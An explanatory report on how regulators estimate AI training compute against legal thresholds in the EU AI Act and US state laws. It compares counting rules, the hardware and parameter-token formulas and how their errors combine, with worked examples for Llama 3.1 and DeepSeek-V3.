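# Measurement error in audits of AI training compute

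## Compute thresholds and the two ways an audit can be wrong

In an audit of training compute, an outsider estimates how many arithmetic operations a company used to train an AI model. The number matters because several laws impose duties only for models trained with more than a set number of operations, called a threshold. Regulators can rarely observe the operations directly, so they estimate the number from the company's records, published details about the model, or the chips and electricity used, and each method has some error. If the error is large, or the true number is close to the threshold, a regulator may accuse a company that obeyed the law or clear one that broke it.

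### Training runs and FLOP

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. During training, a computer passes data through the model, measures how far the output is from what the developer wants, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the difference. It repeats these steps a huge number of times. A training run is this whole process, and for the largest models it uses many thousands of chips for weeks or months.

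Training a model consists almost entirely of simple arithmetic on numbers with a fractional part, called floating-point numbers. One addition or multiplication of these numbers is one floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of operations that count towards training one model. FLOP/s, the number of these operations per second, measures how fast a chip works.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives a worked example. An A100, a widely used Nvidia chip, can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at that rate. A developer would need about 53,000 A100s for a week, or about 1,000 for a year, to reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The American state thresholds are ten times higher. Real runs need more chips or more time because they achieve only a share of the peak rate, called utilisation, which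 an outsider usually has to guess.

### Why laws count operations

Legislators want to identify the most capable models early, before anyone can test them properly, and training compute is one of the few quantities available at that stage. A developer can estimate it before training starts and calculate it before release. Compute also correlates with capability. Researchers have found that models trained with more compute make better predictions, a pattern described by scaling laws. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold spares small companies. Heim and Koessler recommend using compute as an initial filter. Crossing the threshold should trigger notification and closer scrutiny, and tests of the model itself should then determine which safeguards it needs.

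Their case also rests on measurement, where it is weaker than it looks. They describe training compute as simple and cheap to calculate, which is true mainly for the developer, who holds the logs. They add that outsiders such as cloud companies could verify it without learning trade secrets, but they acknowledge that no standard method of measuring it existed. They did not think the details critical, because the compute of the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year, so a twofold error would equal only six months of growth. That is a reasonable answer for a legislator choosing a threshold, but it is less useful to a company whose run came to 80% of the threshold, or to the official who has to decide whether to believe the company.

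### The thresholds and their status

The lowest threshold in force is 10^25 FLOP, set by *Article 51* of the EU AI Act (version consolidated to 27 July 2026). If training a general-purpose model (one that can perform a wide range of tasks) took more than this, the law presumes that the model has "high impact capabilities" and so classes it as a model "with systemic risk". Its provider, the company that puts it on the market, must evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks it poses, report serious incidents and keep it secure. *Article 52* allows a provider to argue that its model, although over the threshold, exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The European Commission can also amend the threshold as the technology changes.

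California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. It has been in effect since 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same threshold. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, but it does not take effect until 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Both states reserve their heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

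The laws differ in what they make a developer disclose about compute. In Europe the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will cross it, and must include the information needed to demonstrate this, so the Commission receives evidence it can check. California requires a public report on each new model. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the statute, lists the report's contents, which include the release date and supported languages but not training compute. The list in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* does not mention training compute either. In practice a developer in those states decides for itself whether it has passed 10^26.

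California's legislature requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definition of a covered model. The department must consider, among other things, whether parties other than the developer can verify that a model is covered.

### Under-reported runs and undeclared runs

Auditors look for two violations, which pose very different problems for an investigator. In the first, a developer reports a run to the regulator but understates its compute, for example by reporting 9 × 10^24 FLOP for a run that used 2 × 10^25. The regulator then has a named model, a claimed figure and a company that must answer questions, and it has to decide whether the figure is credible.

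In the other, the developer never mentions the run. There is no claim to check, and the regulator first has to discover that the run took place. Article 52 covers this case by letting the Commission designate a model as posing systemic risk if it "becomes aware" of one that nobody notified. The article leaves open how the Commission is to become aware. Tips are one route. The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other firms' models, as the lawyer Andreas Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. ("GPAI" stands for general-purpose AI.)

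A very large secret training run may break no European rule if the company keeps the resulting model in-house. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. California's definition applies earlier, because a company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a model with the intention of passing 10^26 operations.

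### False alarms and misses

Statisticians start a test with a null hypothesis, the claim that stands unless the evidence is strong enough to overturn it. In a compute audit, the null hypothesis is that the developer complied, either by keeping the run at or below the threshold or by properly declaring a run above it. This choice fits the law, since the Commission has to find an infringement before it can fine anyone.

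A type-I error, or false positive (false alarm), occurs when the audit flags a developer that complied. Suppose the regulator flags every estimate above 10^25 FLOP. A company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and reports that figure, but the auditor's estimate is 50% too high, at 1.2 × 10^25, so the regulator flags the company. A type-II error, or false negative (miss), occurs when the audit clears a developer that violated the rule. Suppose another company uses 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP but reports 9 × 10^24. The auditor's estimate is 40% too low and matches the false report, so the audit clears the company.

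For a sense of the proportions, imagine 100 audited runs, of which 20 are violations. The figures are invented.

| | Developer complied (80 runs) | Developer violated the rule (20 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| **Audit flags the developer** | 4 (type-I errors) | 15 (violations caught) |
| **Audit clears the developer** | 76 (correctly cleared) | 5 (type-II errors) |

The type-I error rate is 4 out of 80, or 5%. The type-II error rate is 5 out of 20, or 25%, so the regulator has a 75% chance of detecting a violation that it audits. Both rates are read down the columns. The rows show the share of flagged developers who were wrongly accused, which can be much larger than the type-I error rate. Here the regulator flagged 19 developers, and 4 of them, about one in five, had done nothing wrong.

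The table also contains only runs that the regulator knew about. If developers had completely hidden another ten violations, the regulator would have caught 15 out of 30, and more accurate estimates would not have helped it catch those ten.

The regulator can partly control which mistake it makes more often. If it flags developers only when their estimated compute is well above the threshold, it wrongly flags fewer honest developers but misses more violators. A lower cutoff has the opposite effect. Reducing both errors at once requires better measurement.

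All of these errors concern the count of operations. Even if the count is exact, a model below the threshold may still be dangerous. Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that compute is a doubtful proxy for risk and that fixed thresholds may soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler concede that the proxy is imperfect but defend it as a first filter, arguing that better indicators of risk are much harder to measure. An auditor doesn't need to settle this dispute, because the legal test is only whether the training run crossed the threshold.

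### What the EU AI Office can do

Providers of the most advanced models have had to follow the European rules since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later. The AI Office's "first tool of choice" is technical compliance dialogues with providers, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The office reserves its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough.

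The most important power for a compute audit is the request for information. *Article 91* lets the Commission demand the documentation that providers must keep and any additional information it needs to assess compliance, which would seem to include training logs and records of chip use. If the answers are insufficient, *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself, using independent experts if necessary. Under the procedural rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), access may extend to source code, the model's weights (its trained parameters) and the infrastructure that hosts the model, and may match the access the company gives its own employees.

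This access covers the finished model better than the history of its training. An evaluator with the weights can count the parameters exactly, but the weights contain no reliable record of how much data the developer passed through them. The hosting system runs the model after training, so access to it reveals little about the training itself. To count the training operations, the Office therefore depends largely on documents from the company it is examining.

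Fines are meant to keep those documents accurate. *Article 101* sets the maximum at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentional or negligent infringements. The same maximum applies to supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, so it covers under-reporting a training run as well as failing to declare one. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower maximum of 1% for failures to provide information or access, but Article 101 contains no such tier. Christoph estimates that 3% would be more than €9 billion for a company the size of Alphabet. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

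European procedure gives some protection against both kinds of error. Before it fines a provider, the Commission must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply, so a developer flagged by mistake has a chance to produce better records. The EU's Court of Justice can also cancel or reduce the fine afterwards. In urgent cases, however, the Commission can keep a model off the market on a prima facie finding of infringement. The Commission also has some time to correct a miss. It can reopen a case that it closed on the basis of false information, and it has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine. That period restarts whenever the Commission takes an investigative step, up to a limit of ten years in most cases.

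The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after the powers began. Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their special duties. In an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the questions covered how developers protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor use after release. More than 30 companies also received questions about copyright. Virkkunen did not name training compute as a topic, and no public account mentions a question about it, though the requests may still contain one. The emphasis was on what developers do about risk once a model is in the regulated class,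 whereas a compute audit would check whether the right models are in that class.

Staffing will limit how often the EU can audit training compute. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people in late July 2026, and cites a recommendation from the organisation Pour Demain that the EU should have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. With a team of a few dozen, each false alarm takes time that the unit could have spent on a real violation.

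## What counts as training compute

Two auditors can have the same complete logs, make no mistakes and still arrive at different totals for one model, because they may disagree about which computing to count. Developing a model takes a lot of computing besides the main training run. A developer may test methods on small models, abandon a run halfway, use other models to write some of the training data, or train a separate model to grade answers.

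The EU AI Act applies its threshold to the "cumulative" computation used for training. According to recital 111 in the Act's preamble, this includes computation for activities meant to make the model more capable before release, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. Fine-tuning is later, usually shorter training on selected examples. Synthetic data is training material that an AI model produced.

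### The Commission's counting rules

Annex A.1 of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) contains the official rules for counting training compute. As a general rule, a provider should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities, including any compute that directly helps to update the parameters.

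Training compute also includes the compute used to generate synthetic data that the public cannot access. The developer counts every forward pass (each time the generating model turns an input into an output) used to generate the data, including those for rejected samples. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it counts the compute for all 100, because it needed them all to find those 10.

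The Commission then lists compute that a provider need not count:

- Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible, since a provider may be unable to distinguish it from other public data.
- Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), which diagnose the model without improving it.
- Exploratory research and failed experiments, which improve the model only through what people learn from them.
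- Training the "parent" model in distillation, a technique in which a model, usually a smaller one, learns to imitate another. Most researchers call the parent a teacher.
- Training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score a model's answers during training.
- Recomputing activations. These are intermediate results that the backward half of a training step needs, and developers often delete them to save memory and calculate them again later.

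Under the guidelines, providers "need not" count the operations used to recompute activations, so they can choose whether to include them. Recomputing every activation repeats the forward pass, which makes up about a third of the work in a normal training step, so it adds about a third more operations. A provider whose run took 8 × 10^24 FLOP excluding recomputation could report either that figure or almost 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and comply either way.

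The guidelines are not legally binding, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* states, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, so in practice auditors have to apply them. The Commission published the guidelines on 18 July 2025 and has promised to review them as training methods change. In spring 2026, its page for the guidelines still listed only the original text.

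### Counting only what shapes this model's parameters

Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025) propose a narrower rule in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. They would count computing that directly updates the final model's parameters, or that creates inputs specific to that model and dependent on its current state, and exclude everything else.

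Erben and colleagues give AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, as an example of model-specific inputs. Searching for a good move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on that move took about 10^11. The search results were useful because they matched the program's skill at that moment, so Erben and colleagues count the search as training compute. An auditor who counted only the parameter updates would miss more than 99% of the compute.

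Most synthetic data fails both tests, because another developer could train a different model on the same text. Erben and colleagues therefore treat it like text written by people and leave out the compute used to generate it. They add that it is hard to tell whether a dataset contains synthetic text, or which model generated it. They also don't want to favour companies that buy such data over companies that make it themselves.

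These are good practical reasons, but recital 111 explicitly names synthetic data generation, as Erben and colleagues acknowledge. The Commission's rule follows the law more closely but is harder to check. For instance, when the data comes from another company's model, the developer may not know how much compute went into generating it.

| Computing | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
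| Generating private synthetic data | In, with rejected samples | Out, if other models could use the data |
| Generating public synthetic data | Out | Out |
| Failed experiments | Out | Out |
| Training a teacher model | Out | Out |
| Running a teacher model during distillation | Not listed, but in under the general rule | In |
| Training an auxiliary model | Out | Out, unless the two models train each other |
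| Training models that are later merged by averaging their parameters | In, for all of them | In, with any shared base model counted once |
| Training models that later become parts of a mixture-of-experts model (explained below) | In, for all of them | In, for the largest only |
| Low-precision arithmetic | Same as any other | Same as any other |

Erben and colleagues would also let developers skip detailed tracking of minor items that together make up less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks about them. They point out that thresholds are spaced in tenfold steps, so an error of this size matters little on that scale. But it can move a run from just above a threshold to below it. If the threshold were 10^25 FLOP, a developer with a run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, 19% of it in minor items, could leave those items out and report 9.7 × 10^24.

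### One run, two totals

Suppose a company pre-trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, does no other training, and uses another 3 × 10^24 FLOP to generate private synthetic data for the model.

Under the Commission's rule, the total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the European threshold, so the company must notify the Commission. Under Erben and colleagues' rule, the total is 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and the company does not have to notify it. Neither auditor has made a measurement error, yet the higher total is 37.5% above the lower one, a larger gap than the 30% error the Commission allows in a provider's own estimate.

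The share of synthetic data in this example is high but plausible. For phi-4, a language model known for its heavy use of synthetic data, generating the data took about 25% of the pre-training compute budget, according to a 2025 article by the research group Epoch AI and policy writers at Google DeepMind. Epoch AI leaves synthetic data out of its own compute estimates, so its estimate of the invented run would be 8 × 10^24 if it were perfect. A regulator who compared that with a correct declaration of 1.1 × 10^25 would find a discrepancy caused only by the difference in what was counted.

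Two auditors who both follow the Commission's guidelines could disagree about this run. Suppose the company generated its synthetic data in ten equal batches and used only one. If the other nine were rejected samples, they count, and the total stays at 1.1 × 10^25. If they were failed experiments in synthetic data generation, they need not count, and the total falls to 8.3 × 10^24. The chips did the same work in both cases. The total depends on why the company threw the data away, so an auditor would need to see project records written at the time.

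The company could also publish its synthetic dataset and argue that, under the exemption for public data, it no longer had to count the 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to generate the data. The guidelines don't specify who must publish the data or when.

The choice of total also affects companies that modify someone else's model. According to the European Commission, such a company takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. A third of 8 × 10^24 is about 2.7 × 10^24, and a third of 1.1 × 10^25 is about 3.7 × 10^24. A company that used 3 × 10^24 for its changes would therefore be a provider under the smaller total but an ordinary user under the larger.

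### Merged models and low-precision arithmetic

Developers sometimes combine the parameters of several trained models into one, or start a new model from existing ones. In both cases, the Commission asks providers to include the compute that trained all the reused parameters. Erben and colleagues largely agree for models merged by averaging their parameters. They would count any shared base model once and add the compute used to further train each version.

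Erben and colleagues disagree with the Commission about mixture-of-experts models, which consist of many subnetworks and use only a few of them for each input. When a developer builds one out of several complete models, the Commission counts the compute of all of them. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest, because they argue that combining existing models does not necessarily create new abilities. Ten models of 9 × 10^24 FLOP each would therefore count as 9 × 10^25 FLOP under the Commission's rule and 9 × 10^24 under theirs, before any further training. This tenfold gap is much larger than the one over synthetic data. Erben and colleagues recognise that a developer could hide compute this way, but they had seen no sign that the practice would become common and preferred the simpler rule.

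Low-precision arithmetic causes less trouble. Chips can store numbers in 32, 16 or 8 bits, and each halving typically doubles the number of operations they can perform per second. Both rules count every operation equally, whatever its precision. Erben and colleagues argue that this loses little accuracy, because a model trained at 32 bits is only slightly better than one trained with the same number of operations at 16 bits.

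The principle is harder to apply to designs such as BitNet, which replaces most multiplications with much simpler operations on one-bit numbers. Erben and colleagues recommend counting the operations actually performed, and suggest that this could make the total for a large model almost 40 times smaller than the standard formula gives. But they derive that figure from the energy the operations use. An operation that uses a fortieth of the energy is still one operation if all operations count equally, so an auditor should count the operations the chips performed before applying any reduction. California's threshold covers integer as well as floating-point operations, which makes such a reduction harder to justify.

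### Why post-training widens the gap

Post-training is everything a developer does to a model's parameters after pre-training. According to Epoch AI, pre-training accounted for 90 to 99% of training compute when legislators drafted the AI Act, so post-training hardly affected the total. For Llama 3 405B, which Meta released in 2024, Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning on example answers, an important part of post-training, took about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP. That was about 1% of the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP used for pre-training. At these proportions, an auditor who omitted post-training or doubled its compute would rarely have reached a different verdict on a model.

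Training models to reason has increased post-training's share of compute. Erben and colleagues put that share at about 20% for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from early 2025. In its 2025 article, Epoch AI estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while compute for pre-training grew four- to fivefold a year. It thought reasoning training could soon take up most of the total. Growth that fast cannot last long because companies have a limited number of chips, but reasoning training that starts at 10% of pre-training compute needs only one tenfold increase to match it. Most developers do not publish a breakdown by stage, so outsiders have to guess how large post-training's share has become.

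Much of this new compute goes into reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a grader scores them, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The attempts should count under both rules. Erben and colleagues would include them because they depend on the model's current state, and the Commission's general rule covers them because they contribute to the model's capabilities.

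It is less clear whether the work around the attempts counts. If the grader is a reward model, the Commission excludes the compute used to train it but does not mention the compute used to run it. The developers of Kimi K2, a Chinese model, used AI models to write whole practice environments, including tasks, tool descriptions and scoring guides. Epoch AI notes that existing rules don't neatly cover this kind of work. Evaluations cause a similar problem, since a model performs the same kind of operations on test problems as on training problems, but only its attempts at training problems count.

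Suppose a hypothetical model used 6 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training, 3 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning, and 2 × 10^24 for running graders and building environments. Its training compute is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP if the auditor counts the last item and 9 × 10^24 if not, so that choice determines whether the model exceeds a 10^25 FLOP threshold. When post-training was 1% of the total, the choice could not have moved a model of this size across the threshold.

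### Counting the whole project

One way to remove these disputes is to count all the compute a developer uses on a project, regardless of how closely each activity relates to the final model. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes this approach. The count would include failed experiments, abandoned versions and the training of teacher models, all of which the Commission later chose to leave out. If the invented company with the synthetic data had also used 2 × 10^24 FLOP on failed experiments, its total would rise from 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

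Their main concern is gaming, since any exempt activity gives developers a reason to move compute into it. They criticise the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, for creating such loopholes with guidance that leaves out discarded versions and recomputation. They also point to DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million. That figure left out the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, from which DeepSeek-V3 had partly learned by distillation.

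Casper and colleagues would let developers leave out the compute behind open models and datasets that they obtain free from others, since developers often cannot find out how much was used. To stop a company from publishing a half-finished model and then treating it as free, regulators could still count anything the same developer released recently, for example in the six months before the project began. A similar condition would close much of the gap in the Commission's exemption for public synthetic data.

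The other exception is for work done only to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests. Casper and colleagues do not want a compute limit to discourage this work. Erben and colleagues warn against excluding safety training, because it is hard to separate from training that improves capabilities. Counting it is easier to audit, since logs record the chips' activity but not its purpose. Counting it may also do little to discourage safety training. Erben and colleagues calculate that one round of preference tuning, which teaches a model to favour answers that graders rate highly, took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP for Tülu 405B, an openly documented model. The model's original training took 4 × 10^25 FLOP, about 80,000 times as much. If safety training is of similar size to preference tuning, counting it would almost never push a model over a threshold.

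Casper and colleagues' remaining principles concern procedure. Developers could use reasonable estimates where exact figures are unavailable, but they would have to submit an itemised report justifying each estimate and exemption. Laws would set separate thresholds for compute and cost, so that an invoice could reveal purchased data even when nobody knows how much compute was used to produce it. Regulators would regularly update the thresholds and accounting standards.

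If all compute counts, the dispute shifts to where a project begins and ends. A laboratory may run one set of experiments that benefits three later models. If an auditor counts those experiments in full for each model, the three totals add up to more compute than the laboratory used. If the compute is divided among the models, the developer has a reason to assign most of it to a model that is safely below the threshold or already above it. Casper and colleagues accept that some grey areas will remain and rely on the itemised report to expose them. Such a report would also help under the Commission's narrower rules. An auditor who receives separate figures for pre-training, synthetic data, reinforcement learning and discarded work, rather than a single total, can recalculate the total under any rule.

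## Estimating compute from the developer's own records

A developer can estimate its training compute from the number of chips it used, how long they ran and how fast they worked. It can also use the model's size and the amount of text the model processed. Both methods multiply a few numbers from the developer's records, so errors in those numbers affect the result. The European Commission accepts either method, or any other that is accurate enough, and expects providers to document their assumptions.

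### The hardware formula

C = N × L × H × U

Training compute is C = N × L × H × U, where N is the number of chips, L the time they ran in seconds, H the peak rate of one chip in FLOP/s, and U the utilisation. Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak rate of 989 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. Ten thousand H100s running for 30 days at 40% utilisation perform about 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the European threshold of 10^25.

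The developer's scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to chips, records N, the number of chips used. The usual mistake is to count every chip in the cluster instead of only those used for the run. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its Llama 3 models, describes a cluster of 24,000 H100s, but the largest model used at most 16,000 of them. An auditor who entered 24,000 would overestimate the compute by about half. N can also change during a run. Meta lists one configuration with 8,192 chips and two with 16,384. The Commission therefore tells providers to apply the formula to each period separately and add up the results.

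The same logs give L, but elapsed time includes stoppages. Meta counted 466 interruptions in 54 days and reports that training made useful progress for more than 90% of that time. If a developer measures utilisation only while the job is running and the auditor multiplies it by elapsed time, the estimate for a run like Meta's can be up to 11% too high. Copying errors can be far larger. *DeepResearchEval* (2026), a system for testing AI-written research reports, includes a statement that gives the chip-hours for DeepSeek-V3 as "2,788M" instead of 2.788M, a thousandfold error.

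H comes from the manufacturer's data sheet, which lists several peak rates for the same chip. Every operation counts equally whatever its precision, but the auditor needs to know the precision to pick the right rate, since the 8-bit rate is typically twice the 16-bit one. Data sheets may also list a higher rate for calculations in which half of the parameters are zero, but ordinary training does not reach that rate. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database of models, gives the example of MedBERT, a medical language model trained on a single chip for a week. Its developers didn't report the precision, and the choice of precision alone could change the estimate fourfold.

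U is the hardest input to establish. Chips fall short of their peak rate because they wait for data from memory, for other chips, or for earlier steps in the calculation. Erben and colleagues put the typical range for language models at 20 to 60%, and Epoch AI's guide uses 30 to 50% for large runs. Meta achieved 38 to 43%, depending on the configuration, and midday heat changed its training speed by 1 to 2%.

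Developers usually report model FLOP utilisation. They multiply the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) processed per second by the operations each token should need, then divide by the combined peak rate of the chips. Developers calculate the operations per token rather than measure them, so the figure depends on their assumptions about the model. This matters when an auditor tries to use one formula to check the other.

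### How the errors combine

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln C = ln N + ln L + ln H + ln U

If the errors in the inputs are independent, the variance of ln C (a measure of its spread) is the sum of the variances of the four terms. Error bands follow the same rule when the errors in the logarithms are roughly bell-shaped. Let k be the factor above and below an estimate within which the true value lies with 90% probability. Then:

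(ln k_C)² = (ln k_N)² + (ln k_L)² + (ln k_H)² + (ln k_U)²

Because the terms are squared, the largest one dominates. An auditor who knows only that utilisation is between 20 and 60% should guess about 35%, which is a factor of 1.73 from either end. If that range is treated as a 90% band, and the auditor knows the number of chips to within a factor of 1.05, the running time to within 1.10, and the peak rate exactly, the band for the total is a factor of 1.75. Perfect records of chips and hours would only reduce it to 1.73. Reliable logs that fixed utilisation to within a factor of 1.05 would instead reduce it to 1.12.

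The rule assumes that errors are independent, but some of these are linked. Utilisation is a share of a particular peak rate, so if a developer reports 40% of the 16-bit rate and an auditor multiplies that figure by the 8-bit rate, the estimate doubles. Deliberate errors are also linked, because they all push the estimate in the same direction. Three independent errors of 10% would usually partly cancel, but a developer that understates three inputs by 10% each lowers the total by 27%, and each change would look like ordinary imprecision.

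### The architecture formula

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens it processes during training. The formula comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020).

The 6 comes from the two halves of a training step. In the forward pass, the chip multiplies each active parameter by a number from the model's previous layer and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. To work out how to reduce the model's error, the backward pass calculates how the error depends on each parameter and on the numbers that each layer received. Each of these two calculations takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so together they add four operations per parameter.

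Some measuring tools count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as a single operation, because the chip performs them in one instruction. This halves the total. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, an older guide, warns against profilers, which are programs that count operations as a model runs. The profilers tested for it skipped some operations and gave unreliable results once the backward pass was included. Erben and colleagues are more optimistic about profilers and recommend them for identifying which parameters a complex model uses. An auditor who relies on a profiler should first test it on a model whose operations are easy to count by hand.

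The developer's configuration files record P, and anyone with the weights can check the total. In a mixture-of-experts model, the number of parameters active for each token is harder to establish. The Commission's guidelines define P as the total number of parameters but offer the formula only for some "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. For mixture-of-experts models, standard practice is to count active parameters. *UberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data, does so for Trinity Large, which uses 13 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, and arrives at 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The total parameter count would have given 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

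Even the active parameter count may not be a single figure. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) lists it as "8B/16B". An auditor would have to find out how many training tokens used each count, or accept a twofold uncertainty.

The software that feeds data to the model records D. An auditor needs D to be the number of tokens processed, which may be very different from the size of the dataset. In one of the Commission's examples, a model is trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times over, about 10 trillion in all, so using the size of the dataset would make the estimate 164 times too low. Developers also sometimes return to an earlier saved version when training becomes unstable, then process more data from there. A planned token count leaves out the compute used for the abandoned work.

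### When long texts break the formula

The formula leaves out attention, the part of a language model that compares each token with earlier ones in the same text. Attention takes more operations per token as texts get longer. *CWM* (2025), Meta's report on a model for writing code, adds 6 × S × d × L operations per token to account for this, where S is the length of the text in tokens, d is the model's width (how many numbers represent each token) and L here is the number of layers. For a standard design, this increases the simple estimate by a fraction of about S ÷ (12d).

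*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* leaves out the compute used for attention only when a model's width is much greater than a twelfth of the text length. The Commission's guidelines cite that paper but seem to misstate this condition, comparing a twelfth of the text length with the model's total number of parameters instead of its width. Any modern language model passes that test easily. A developer that trained mainly on very long texts could therefore follow the guidelines in good faith and still report far too little compute.

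Llama 3.1 405B shows the size of the effect. It has 405 billion parameters, all active, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 4.05 × 10^11 × 1.56 × 10^13 ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This matches Meta's own figure. Erben and colleagues' more detailed count, which includes attention, gives 4.06 × 10^25, about 7% more. A simple calculation reproduces their result closely. The model has 126 layers and a width of 16,384, so attention adds about 4% on texts of 8,192 tokens and 67% on texts of 131,072. If 5% of the training used the longer texts, the total is about 4.07 × 10^25, and nearly half of the added compute comes from those texts.

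Meta's description is also slightly unclear about whether the 15.6 trillion tokens include the roughly 800 billion used for long-text training. Erben and colleagues seem to include them, but Meta describes the 15.6 trillion as the standard stage, with long-text training coming afterwards. If the 800 billion were additional, the detailed count would rise to about 4.3 × 10^25.

The hardware records are consistent with these figures. If 16,384 chips each ran at the reported 400 trillion operations per second for 90% of the 54 days that Meta described, they would have performed about 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP, a plausible share of the total. The differences between the estimates do not affect Llama's legal position, since every estimate is about four times the European threshold and well below the American ones.

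### DeepSeek-V3: one model on both sides of the threshold

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek pre-trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, and the official training took 2.788 million H800 chip-hours. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia modified to comply with export rules. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) explains that the changes reduced the chip's 64-bit performance and the speed of its connections to other chips. Its peak rates for AI training should therefore be the same as the H100's.

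These records support very different estimates:

| Method | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture formula, active parameters | 3.3 × 10^24 | No |
| DeepSeek's own count per token | 3.7 × 10^24 | No |
| Hardware formula, 40% of the 16-bit peak | 4.0 × 10^24 | No |
| Hardware formula, 40% of the 8-bit peak | 7.9 × 10^24 | No |
| Hardware formula, 60% of the 8-bit peak | 1.2 × 10^25 | Yes |
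| Architecture formula, total parameters | 6.0 × 10^25 | Yes |

The second row uses a figure from Zhao and colleagues at DeepSeek. They calculated 250 billion operations per token for texts of 4,096 tokens, compared with 222 billion from the simple formula. Attention probably explains most of the difference.

The last row is a clear false positive. An auditor who overlooked the word "dense" in the Commission's guidelines, or who knew only the model's headline size, would overestimate its compute 18-fold and accuse the company of exceeding the threshold when the model was at about a third of it.

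The errors in the hardware estimates are harder to spot because each input can look reasonable. DeepSeek did most of its matrix multiplication with 8-bit numbers, so an auditor might use the 8-bit peak rate and assume an ordinary 40% utilisation, but the result would be more than twice the operation count. The 2.664 million hours of pre-training imply that the company achieved only about 17 to 20% of the 8-bit peak. It kept attention and several other parts of the model in higher precision, and some of each chip's processing units were busy with communication. The same performance is 35 to 39% of the 16-bit peak, well within the 20 to 60% range. That range comes mostly from experience with 16-bit training, so an auditor can't assume it applies to a faster format.

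Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak rate of the smallest number format when different jobs share the same chips and the logs do not record them separately. They accept that this may overestimate compute and consider it the cautious choice. It lowers the risk of missing a violation, but here, combined with a utilisation guess at the top of the usual range, it would have put a compliant company over the threshold.

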